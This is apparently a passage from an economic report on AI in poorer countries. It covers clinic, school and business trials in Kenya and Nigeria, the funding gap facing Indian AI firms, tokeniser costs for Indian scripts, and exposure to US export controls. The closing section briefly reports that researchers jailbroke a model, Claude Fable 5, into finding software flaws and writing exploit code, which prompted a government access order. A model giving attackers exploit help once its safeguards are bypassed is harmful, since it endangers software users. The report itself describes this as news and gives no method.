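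Cheap models do not reach everyone. Microsoft estimated that about 25 percent of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14 percent in the South, and that the gap had widened slightly since the first half. OpenAI's researchers found that by May 2025 ChatGPT's user numbers were growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Both can be true because a small number of users can grow faster than a large one and still fall further behind. Fewer than four in ten Africans use the internet, and lower token prices do not directly help the rest.

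Adoption figures measure how many people use AI, but not whether they benefit. A student, for example, may use it to avoid learning. Researchers have run field experiments in Kenyan clinics, Nigerian schools and small Kenyan businesses to test whether AI helps the people who use it.

### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Because doctors are scarce, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. In early 2025 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. When an officer finishes typing in a main field, such as the diagnosis, the system sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks them against Kenyan guidelines and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow means optional advice, and red opens a warning that the officer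 must read before continuing but may then ignore.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found that officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The tool averted a diagnostic error in about one of every 18 visits, and at that rate it would avert them in 22,000 visits a year at Penda. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Penda, OpenAI or Nairobi County.

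Researchers in Nairobi and Birmingham then led a more rigorous trial, with some Penda staff among the authors but nobody from OpenAI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their main measure, chosen in advance, was whether treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group.

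Those raw percentages are slightly misleading because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23 percent of the AI group's patients and 9 percent of the other group's. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. That range is equivalent to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

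The officers' work did improve. Experts who read 2,000 sets of notes were more likely to approve the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had the tool. They also judged about 92 percent of a sample of red warnings to be safe and appropriate. Officers followed only a fifth of these warnings completely, and the experts thought most of their decisions about whether to follow them were wrong. This may explain some of the missing benefit.

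Averages can also miss rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and credits the tool with making her refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite.

The most useful number for judging extraction is the model's cost, which was 4 cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient in the AI group, with a range from 4 to 25 cents. At 1,000 patients a day, Penda would send about $40 abroad and save about $150. Agweyu and colleagues made this comparison after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building and running the system. Still, it's hard to see a 4-cent fee as extraction. Penda also designed the tool so that another company's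 model could replace GPT-4o.

### Twelve afternoons in Benin City

In June and July 2024, World Bank researchers invited students at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, to twelve 90-minute English lessons after school. The lessons used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Students sat in pairs at a computer, began with a prompt from the teacher and then talked with the chatbot, while the teacher walked round and kept them on the subject. The prompts instructed the chatbot to act as a tutor and to avoid simply giving answers.

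In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) assigned 657 volunteers to the lessons by lottery and compared them with 671 who lost. The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year. The 0.21 gain is enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile, and is about twice the gain in most trials of school programmes in poorer countries.

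There are reasons to discount this result. Students who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so the comparison cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of 18 hours of supervised English. Only 64 percent of the winners and 50 percent of the losers took the final test, and the students who missed it may have differed between the groups. Without the largest school, the effect falls by half, to 0.16. De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. Almost nothing in education has produced gains that large, and six weeks with a tool that was new to students are a weak basis for expecting them.

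Other trials have had mixed results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares the Nigerian trial with others, including physics experiments in which AI help made no clear difference to end-of-term exam scores. In a Turkish school, students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than the rest once they had to work without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this drop. In Ghana, though, an hour a week with an AI mathematics tutor on a phone raised scores by 0.36 standard deviations.

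Microsoft received no fee in Benin City. The costs were for Nigerian teachers and monitors, the computer rooms and the internet connection. Microsoft did gain a few hundred new account holders, and Kwet thought it wanted the same benefit when it gave free software to South African schools in 2002.

### Business advice on WhatsApp

The shopkeepers in the Nairobi payment example are invented, but Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied real Kenyan business owners in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). They recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements and randomly gave some a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. The owners ran businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and computer shops. Half were under about 26, and most had been to college, so they were better educated than most Kenyan traders.

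On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to sales and profits over the next two months. But owners whose businesses had performed above the median beforehand gained about 15 percent, while those below it lost about 8 percent. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent and reports the gain slightly more cautiously.

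Weak and strong owners asked similar questions and received similar suggestions, nearly two dozen each on average. Their results differed because of how they judged which suggestions to follow, and the chatbot did not supply that judgement. The weaker owners more often followed generic advice to cut prices and advertise, which costs money and works only for some businesses. The stronger ones chose suggestions that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

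If a weak business pays 580 shillings a month for an AI assistant whose advice lowers its profits, the fee reduces them further, even though no foreign company has overcharged it.

### Why nobody has a net figure

The sum that would settle the question is easy to write down:

*N = B + W − P − D*

*B* is what AI is worth to its users before subtracting what they pay for it, *W* is what the country earns from data work and similar exports minus the harm to workers, *P* is what the country pays abroad, and *D* is the value of the data it gives up. If *N* is positive, the country is better off than it would be without AI.

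*P* is the only term that governments come close to measuring, and they count it together with unrelated services and assign much of it to Ireland. Profits are also hard to trace, since a company can book them wherever it holds its contracts and patents. *D* has no market price. An international standard for national accounts adopted in 2025 counts data as an asset for the first time, but values it mainly by what it costs to collect. Under that rule, data that a company collects for almost nothing is worth almost nothing, and whether such data is worth so little is the point in dispute.

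*B* is probably the largest term, and free services barely appear in it. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the value of these services in the United States at $97 billion for 2024 by asking people how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. Kenyans would give lower answers even if they valued AI just as much, because someone who earns $200 a month will accept a smaller sum for almost anything. Dollar totals would therefore understate what the poor gain. They would also count some harmful uses as benefits, since the weak businesses in the Kenyan trial might well have asked to keep their adviser.

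Even with a reliable *N*, Kwet and the buyers of AI could still disagree. Suppose an AI service is worth 100 shillings to its user, costs 10 to provide and sells for 60. The user gains 40 and the foreign company gains 50. The country is better off than without the service, as the buyers say, but the company takes more than half of the benefit because it has no competitor. With several competitors, the price might fall to 15 and the user would gain 85. Extraction in Kwet's sense is the 45-shilling difference in the user's gain, and measuring it would require knowing the price in a competitive market that does not exist.

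### Winners and losers within a country

A national total also does not show who benefits. In Benin City, students from better-off homes and students who already had better marks gained more. Girls gained more than boys, though one weak girls' school may explain that. The nine schools were in the trial because they had computer rooms. Penda is a private company in a city, with electronic records since 2017 and regular audits. A public clinic in northern Kenya with paper files has more errors to prevent but would find it harder to install the tool.

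In the business trial, gains went to owners who were already ahead. Suppose a strong shop earning 30,000 shillings a month gains 15 percent and a weak one earning 5,000 loses 8 percent. Together they earn 4,100 shillings more a month, but the weak shop earns 400 less. A finance minister who looked only at the total would miss that loss.

AI does not always help the strongest workers most. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer service agents, most of them in the Philippines, who received suggested replies from an AI system. The agents resolved about 14 percent more problems per hour. The newest and least skilled improved by about a third, while the most experienced hardly gained. The system was trained on the best agents' conversations, and its suggestions spread those agents' habits to beginners. Unlike the Kenyan business owners, the agents did one well-defined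 job and did not have to choose among two dozen ideas.

A customer-support agent who performs better with AI does not necessarily earn more. Her employer serves an American software company, which can use the improvement to shorten queues, get a cheaper contract or reduce the number of agents. The experienced agents whose conversations trained the system had the most to lose, because beginners could now do more of what had made those agents valuable. They were not paid for the use of their conversations.

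## Why local AI companies lag behind

The AI tools that researchers tested in Nairobi's clinics, Benin City's schools and small Kenyan businesses all ran on OpenAI's models. Companies in India, Brazil and South Africa build models too, and some are very good at languages that American firms have neglected. These companies are still tiny beside their foreign rivals, and people disagree about whether the companies' own countries are holding them back or foreign firms are crowding them out.

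### A gap of 337 to 1

Of the reasons local AI companies lag behind, lack of money is the easiest to measure. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. It received about $91.6 billion from that sale and another $26.0 billion from seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which bought shares privately at the same price (Anthropic, 2026). Sarvam AI, the Bengaluru company that India's government picked to build a national language model, has raised close to $349 million since it started in 2023, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Anthropic's two share sales raised about 337 times as much.

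The ratio is larger over the whole year. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February, and Fortune (2026) reported another $65 billion in May. With the November sale, the total is $212.6 billion, or 609 times everything Sarvam has ever raised.

Leading Chinese developers are much closer to Sarvam's size. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised about $558 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, after several private funding rounds. Krutrim, Sarvam's best-known Indian rival, raised $50 million in 2024. Lelapa AI in Johannesburg raised $2.5 million in 2023 from investors including Mozilla's venture fund.

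| Company | Country | Money raised | Anthropic's November proceeds as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | China | $558 million (2026 listing) | 211 |
| Sarvam | India | $349 million (all rounds) | 337 |
| Krutrim | India | $50 million (2024 round) | 2,352 |
| Lelapa | South Africa | $2.5 million (2023 round) | 47,040 |

The gap in computing power is similarly large. Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam can use about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and hopes to reach 10,000. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough.

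In India, ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users by May 2026, Gemini had 229 million and Claude had 72.3 million, according to figures from the market researcher Sensor Tower that Dhruvaraj cites. Krutrim's assistant, Kruti, had about 207,000 downloads in 2025. Indians spent 622 million rupees (about $6.5 million at 95 rupees to the dollar) in the Claude app between April and June 2026, more than the 451 million rupees Sarvam earned in the whole year to March.

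### Sarvam's first three years

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, who had both worked on India's public digital systems, founded Sarvam AI in August 2023. In April 2025 the government chose it from 67 applicants to build a large language model for the nation and offered it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. In *The Government of India selects Sarvam* (2025), the company promised to build a model from scratch that could reason, handle speech and serve the whole population.

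Four weeks later Sarvam released something more modest. Sarvam-M was Mistral Small, an open model from a French company, with further training in ten Indian languages. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, pointed out on X that the model had only 23 downloads in its first two days. Two Korean students had made a speech model called Dia that had about 200,000 downloads in a month. Das called the contrast "embarrassing", according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model*, and thought nobody was asking for a slightly better Indian-language model. (Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic.)

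The download count was a bad measure. *Trying the Sarvam-M 24B Indic LLM* (DeepakNess, 2025) recorded 269,186 downloads by 4 June, but that number is not much better, because automated systems can download a model thousands of times. Das's question about demand was harder to answer. Some people who replied to him thought Indians simply prefer English online. Others blamed Sarvam's marketing and said the company should have shown what the model could do for an elderly person who cannot type.

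Sarvam then built two models from scratch, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, and presented them at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. They have roughly 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Sarvam trained the larger one on 12 trillion tokens, all on computers in India, and let anyone download both. Each model has many sub-networks, called "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token. The larger model uses about a tenth of its parameters at a time, which makes it cheap to run.

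How good the models are depends on the test. In Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the larger one beats GLM-4.5-Air, a Zhipu model of the same size, on 13 of 14 tests. The testing firm's verdict in Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) was less kind, giving Sarvam 105B a score of 18 against 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI had given away the previous August. (The firm has since changed its index, so these numbers do not compare with the 58 it gave Claude Opus 5.5 in October.)

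Much of the difference comes from what the firm measures. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5 percent of hard command-line tasks, compared with 20.5 percent for GLM-4.5-Air. On a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Sarvam 105B guessed when it should have declined to answer. However, it scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air on the firm's combined measure of multi-step tasks, 25 to 21, and was a large improvement on Sarvam-M, which scored 8 overall.

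In June 2026 Sarvam raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, including $150 million from the Indian IT company HCLTech, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). Nvidia was the largest investor in a $75 million extension in August, putting in about $25 million for 1.66 percent of the company, as Tasneem Kanchwala of Mumbai's Free Press Journal reported in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*. Nvidia stands to benefit because Sarvam will spend much of its new capital on computing.

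By November the *Financial Times* was writing that India was counting on Sarvam to keep it from becoming a "digital colony", according to Techkoll's *Sarvam har fått statligt stöd och hämtat 234 miljoner dollar* (2026), a Swedish news item. That month Sarvam released an improved 105B model. It averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, against 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its price was less than a fifth of Flash-Lite's, according to a comparison cited in Kanchwala's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Flash-Lite is Google's cheap model, not its best, but a bank that wants to answer ten million phone calls would probably consider cheap models anyway.

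### Krutrim, Maritaca and Lelapa

Krutrim had a better start than Sarvam in some ways. Its founder, Bhavish Aggarwal, already ran the ride-hailing company Ola and could offer an assistant to its passengers. A 2024 funding round valued Krutrim at more than $1 billion. In 2025 it laid off nearly 200 people and lost six senior executives between April and the autumn, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Ola Krutrim Cuts 50 More Jobs*, which attributes the weak uptake of its products partly to gaps in the technology. Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline* reports that Krutrim's assistant, Kruti, later disappeared from the app stores, the web and Ola's own app. Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?* cites sources who said staff numbers had fallen from more than 550 in August 2025 to about 150 or 160 in March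 2026. Krutrim has paused its work on language models and chips, and now rents out cloud computing.

In 2023, researchers at Maritaca AI, in Campinas, Brazil, took models that others had already trained, including Meta's LLaMA, and trained them further on Portuguese text, using 3 percent or less of the original computing budget. Their largest model, Sabiá-65B, matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a set of 14 Portuguese tests. A year later they reported that its successor, Sabiá-3, matched the leading models on average across Brazilian academic and professional exams, at a third to a quarter of the price per token. But the first Sabiá models existed only because Meta had released LLaMA.

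Lelapa works on a still smaller scale. One of its founders, Jade Abbott, had helped start Masakhane, a network of African researchers who build language tools together. Lelapa's main product, Vulavula, transcribes and analyses speech and text in languages such as isiZulu and Sesotho. In 2024 Lelapa released InkubaLM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters. It was trained on 2.4 billion tokens, a five-thousandth of what Sarvam used for its 105B model. InkubaLM is small enough to run where computing power is scarce, and Lelapa does not claim that it competes with ChatGPT.

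### Chips

When chips are short, manufacturers favour bulk buyers, so a small company in Johannesburg rents what is left at a higher hourly price. This surely limits the size of the models it can train. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that about two-thirds of the government-backed models that countries train from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

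But a shortage of chips cannot explain all of Sarvam's gap. The government allocated it 4,096 chips for six months, or about 17.9 million chip-hours if Sarvam received all of them. China's DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, on a weaker version of the same chip, for the final training run of the 671-billion-parameter model behind its success in early 2025. Sarvam had up to six times as many chip-hours but produced a smaller and weaker model.

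The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek. Its figure excludes the experiments before the final run, and the hedge fund that owns it had bought around 10,000 Nvidia chips years earlier. Sarvam's allocation had to cover two models and all the trial and error. Still, the difference suggests that what Sarvam lacked by 2026 was practice, which engineers gain from having chips to work with for several years.

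Besides supplying hardware, Nvidia's engineers helped build Sarvam's models and make them run faster, using Nvidia's own training software, according to the company. DeepSeek had to do that kind of work itself, partly because American export controls left it with slower chips, and it became very good at it.

### Capital

Investors have good reason to avoid companies that build AI models in poor countries. Training costs as much there as anywhere else, while customers in India or Nigeria pay less than those in America. Sarvam's yearly revenue of about $4.7 million would rent roughly 2.4 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, fewer than DeepSeek used for one training run.

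But India as a whole is not short of money. In September 2025 Infosys, which Nandan Nilekani chairs, announced a buyback of its own shares worth 18,000 crore rupees (about $2 billion), more than five times what Sarvam has raised in total. Infosys could afford to fund a company like Sarvam, but Nilekani thinks that would be a poor use of the money. N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of India's largest IT company, TCS, shares his preference for applications over giant models, according to Outlook Business. If Nilekani is right, investors who decline to fund Sarvam are judging the business sensibly, not holding it back.

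Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, thinks the opposite. HCLTech's $150 million shows that at least one big IT company was willing to take the risk, but the money came three years after ChatGPT's release.

South Africa has large pension funds and banks, so Lelapa's $2.5 million in funding probably also reflects investors' choices rather than a lack of capital. In countries such as Malawi, however, no local investor could provide that much.

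The Indian government helped Sarvam less than the headlines suggested. It put its support at 246.72 crore rupees, about $26 million, in the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). Kumar says that Sarvam got a 40 percent discount on computing and that the money went to the cloud providers. If the government's figure is the full price of the computing, the discount was worth about $10 million.

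### Engineers who leave

Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar took their first degrees in India but were working at Google in California when they and six colleagues published the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. MacroPolo, an American think tank, tracked researchers with papers at a leading AI conference and found that in 2019 nearly all of those with Indian first degrees had also gone abroad. In its 2022 count, about a fifth had stayed in India.

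Pay is a major reason researchers leave local AI companies. In 2025 Meta offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million, about twenty times the yearly revenue of the Indian company Sarvam. Leading laboratories also let researchers work with thousands of chips and with people who have trained large models before, experience that hardly anybody has outside a few companies. Each departure makes the local team a slightly worse place to learn, which gives the remaining researchers more reason to leave.

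Emigrants can return, and while abroad they sometimes send home money, contacts and contracts. Sarvam plans to open an American office to attract AI engineers of Indian origin, according to DoNews' *印度Sarvam AI宣布研发万亿参数AI模型* (2026). Stanford HAI measured a fall in migration to the United States, which may also help Sarvam.

DeepSeek is again the most useful comparison. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. China could therefore catch up without bringing its emigrants back, because it had enough good universities and companies able to hire their graduates.

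Bangladesh's shortage of AI workers stems more from a lack of university training than from emigration. For *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (2026), Sultana, Samad and colleagues examined 35 computing programmes and interviewed 59 students, teachers and software professionals. They found outdated courses, teachers with few opportunities to learn new methods, and very little access to powerful computers. The interviews cover only four universities and five companies, all fairly prominent, so conditions elsewhere are probably worse.

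### Little text, in too many pieces

Language models need an enormous amount of text, and most of the text online is in English. Hindi has more than half a billion speakers but has made up only about 0.2 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, the largest free archive of the web. An investor cited in Outlook Business puts Indian languages below 0.01 percent of the public datasets that developers use, which looks too low given Hindi's share. A developer can fill part of the gap by translating English text or generating new text with another model, as Sarvam did, but translated text carries over foreign examples and assumptions.

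Script also affects cost, because providers charge by the token and the same sentence takes more tokens in some scripts than in others. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens. Developers usually build one by starting with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joining the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text until they have a set number of tokens, perhaps 100,000. If the sample is mostly English, most of the joined tokens will be parts of English words.

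"Hello" becomes one token. A computer stores each of its letters in one byte but needs three bytes for a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The greeting *namaste* has six such characters, so it starts out as 18 bytes, and it may remain split into several tokens if the text used to build the tokenizer contains little Hindi.

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published the number of tokens that one short greeting took in 20 languages, with GPT-4's tokeniser and with a new one. At the 0.9 cents per question from the Nairobi example, a shopkeeper who asks 200 questions a month in English costs a company $1.80 a month for the model. If the whole exchange is in the customer's language and its token count grows in the same proportion as the greeting's did, the monthly bills are as follows.

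| Language | Tokens with GPT-4 | Monthly bill | Tokens with GPT-4o | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | $1.80 | 24 | $1.80 |
| Hindi | 90 | $6.00 | 31 | $2.33 |
| Tamil | 116 | $7.73 | 35 | $2.63 |
| Telugu | 159 | $10.60 | 45 | $3.38 |

With the old tokeniser, a company serving Telugu speakers would pay almost six times as much as one serving English speakers for the same conversation. Its customers would also wait longer, because a model writes one token at a time, and each request could hold much less text. With the new tokeniser, the company would pay a little under twice as much. Languages in Latin script, such as Swahili, are less affected, although an English-trained tokeniser still splits up their long words.

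The token penalty on Indian languages cost Indian companies money, but it gave local AI firms only a brief advantage because a foreign firm could fix it whenever it chose to. Sarvam AI has a tokeniser built for all 22 of India's officially listed languages, in 12 scripts, and reports the biggest savings in smaller languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. But OpenAI removed most of the penalty for the larger languages in a single release.

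### Free plans for Indian phones

In July 2025 the Indian phone company Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid AI search service. At the end of October Google and Reliance's Jio offered customers on unlimited 5G plans 18 free months of a Gemini subscription worth 35,100 rupees, starting with those aged 18 to 25. Five days later OpenAI began giving new Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, which had cost 399 rupees a month.

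The foreign company gains users who get used to its product, and in some cases their data, at a time when many Indians are trying AI for the first time. The phone company gives its customers a reason to stay. A local developer would have to offer its product for free too, without a profitable business elsewhere to cover the cost. If each of ChatGPT's 330 million monthly users in India cost OpenAI a dollar a year to serve, the bill would be $330 million, nearly as much as Sarvam has ever raised.

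Google can also put Gemini on Indian smartphones without asking anyone to download it, because roughly 95 percent of them run its Android system. Meta can do the same with its assistant in WhatsApp, which has more than half a billion Indian users.

It is hard to tell how much the giveaways have hurt Indian companies. Krutrim was already laying people off in the summer of 2025, months before Google's and OpenAI's offers, so the offers cannot have caused its troubles. Sarvam sells mainly to companies and governments, which do not choose a supplier because their staff got a free subscription with a phone plan. The most likely harm is that the prospect of competing with free products deterred investors from backing new consumer assistants, but no statistic counts companies that were never started. It is also unclear whether the free plans will keep customers for long. The first of OpenAI's free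 one-year plans expired only in November 2026, and people who are used to one free chatbot can move to another more easily than a bank can switch cloud providers.

Indian companies had lost on distribution before. Outlook Business cites Hike, a messaging app that closed its chat service in 2021 because it could not compete with WhatsApp, and Koo, a Twitter rival that shut in 2024 despite more than 80 million downloads. People join a social network because their friends are on it, which strongly protects the leader. Chatbots mostly lack that effect, so a better Indian one would have more of a chance than Koo did.

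### Where local firms lead

Speech is the clearest case. Sarvam's transcription model handles all 22 of India's scheduled languages, phone-quality audio, and the mix of Hindi and English common in Indian conversation. *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, an article from the Indian accountants' institute (ICAI), reports that Sarvam's speech and document-reading models beat Gemini and ChatGPT on tests built around Indian material. Das, who had called Sarvam-M embarrassing, tried these models in February 2026, wrote "I was wrong", and called them the best available for Indian languages, according to *Silicon Valley critic takes U-turn on Indian startup Sarvam AI* (Gupta, 2026).

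Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam transcribes more than 500,000 hours of audio a month, runs voice services for the Aadhaar identity system in 10 languages, and is deploying a phone agent for an insurer with 80 million customers.

Speech technology suits small companies because the models are much smaller than frontier language models and a company can collect the data itself by paying people to talk. Intron, founded by a Nigerian doctor, built speech recognition for African hospitals from 3.5 million clips recorded by more than 18,000 people with 288 accents. It had raised only $1.6 million by mid-2024.

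The lead in translation is less secure. Sarvam's translation model covers the same 22 languages, but Sarvam built it on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*. Google added 110 languages, about a quarter of them African, to its own translation service in 2024.

Sarvam reports that its 105B model won about 90 percent of comparisons with other open models in ordinary written conversation in Indian languages. The comparisons did not include the newest ChatGPT. Sarvam's researchers wrote 110 prompts in English, translated them into each language in both native script and Latin letters, and had Google's Gemini 3 judge the answers. This is a reasonable test of fluency, but a weaker test of whether the model can handle the questions a farmer in Odisha would ask, because every prompt was first written in English.

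### Crowded out or held back?

If foreign firms crowd out local ones, local firms should do well wherever foreign firms are absent. If domestic conditions hold local firms back instead, they should stay weak even there, and countries with plenty of engineers and capital should produce strong companies in markets open to foreign firms.

China blocks Google and Facebook, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent could serve hundreds of millions of users without competing with those American firms. China also had the universities, factories and investors needed to develop AI.

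Iran has shielded its technology companies from foreign competitors but has lacked most of the other conditions they need to build advanced AI. It has blocked Facebook and YouTube for most of the time since 2009, and Iranian companies built a successful ride-hailing app and video site behind that barrier. None has built a language model close to the leading ones. American sanctions keep advanced chips out of Iran, so this does not fairly measure its engineers' ability, but it does show that keeping out competitors is not enough.

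South Korea is closer to the opposite case, a rich country with many engineers and an open market. Its search company Naver has competed successfully with Google for two decades, and Korean institutions ranked third in Stanford HAI's count of notable models. Yet ChatGPT is the country's most popular chatbot, and in 2025 Kakao, which runs the main Korean messaging app, added ChatGPT to the app.

India's 2020 ban on TikTok, which had about 200 million Indian users, was a rough test of whether foreign platforms crowd out local ones. Indian video apps such as Moj and Josh gained tens of millions of users within months. Then Instagram and YouTube, which India had not banned, added short videos and took most of the audience. People who believe in crowding out can argue that the ban should have been wider, while skeptics can argue that the Indian apps had a head start and failed to use it well.

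Foreign competition cannot explain why Krutrim collapsed while Sarvam grew, because both faced the same rivals in the same market at the same time. Sarvam avoided consumer chatbots, where foreign companies are strongest, and sold speech and document tools to institutions that want their data to stay in India, while Krutrim released an assistant in the app stores. Both have since begun renting out computing power. Critics object that Sarvam's service runs other developers' open models. Kumar replies that Sarvam paid for the service's chips without government help and that Indian companies need the service.

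Companies that build on other companies' technology do much better. Qure.ai, in Mumbai, makes software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis and other diseases, and hospitals and clinics in more than 90 countries use it. In Southeast Asia, Grab competed with Uber by offering cash payments and motorbike taxis until Uber sold it the regional business in 2018. American control of the underlying technology did not stop either company, and cheap cloud services and phones probably helped.

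A rough calculation shows how much crowding out could matter for models. Indians spent about 201 crore rupees in the ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity apps between April and June 2026. If a ban had sent all spending at that rate to Sarvam for a year, the company would have gained about $85 million. That is eighteen times its revenue and would have changed the company completely, but it is a 1,400th of what Anthropic received in November. The calculation leaves out Gemini, web purchases and business contracts, so the true figure is larger, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger to pay for a frontier model.

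Conditions at home explain most of the gap in models, while foreign dominance explains more of the gap in users. The two also reinforce each other, because foreign companies' revenue pays the salaries that draw engineers away. Protection from foreign competition would help Sarvam far more than Lelapa, because Sarvam has a home market of 1.4 billion people, while isiZulu, which Lelapa serves, has about 13 million first-language speakers, many of whom cannot afford a subscription.

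## Can a country be cut off from American AI?

Sarvam trained its models on Nvidia's chips, Maritaca built its first models on Meta's LLaMA, and the Nairobi company in the Swahili example pays to use a model on an American company's servers. If Washington ordered all three suppliers to stop serving foreigners, the Nairobi company could lose its product within hours. Sarvam would keep the chips it has but couldn't buy more from Nvidia. The order would have little effect on Maritaca at first, because it has its own copy of LLaMA.

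### How supply stops at each layer

American officials cut off a country's supply of chips by refusing export licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which buyers need a licence, and its rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because they are made with American technology. Chips that have already arrived keep working until they fail or cost more in electricity than they earn, so the buyer falls behind slowly. If a country with 1 percent of the world's AI compute could buy no more chips, its share would fall to 0.4 percent after one year and 0.16 percent after two, assuming the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of new compute have.

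A cloud company can suspend an account in minutes. The customer loses the programs that ran there and any files it did not copy elsewhere. Rebuilding on another cloud can take months. In October 2019 the American software company Adobe told its customers in Venezuela that it would close all their accounts to comply with US sanctions. It dropped the plan three weeks later, after the US government gave it a licence.

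API access is the quickest to cut off, since the customer holds no part of the model and its owner only has to stop answering requests. It is also the easiest to replace, because a well-designed application, like the one in Penda's clinics, can send the same request to another company's model. But customers may not know what they need to replace. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that sales tools and coding programs may call a model behind the scenes, and that some switch to the newest version automatically.

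Nobody can recall model weights once they have been downloaded, so neither the developer nor the US government could switch off the copy at the university in Kampala, though it would become outdated. The Biden administration tried to put export controls on some model weights in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains.

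### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software against attack.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received an order at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, 12 June, to stop any foreign national from using either model. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026).

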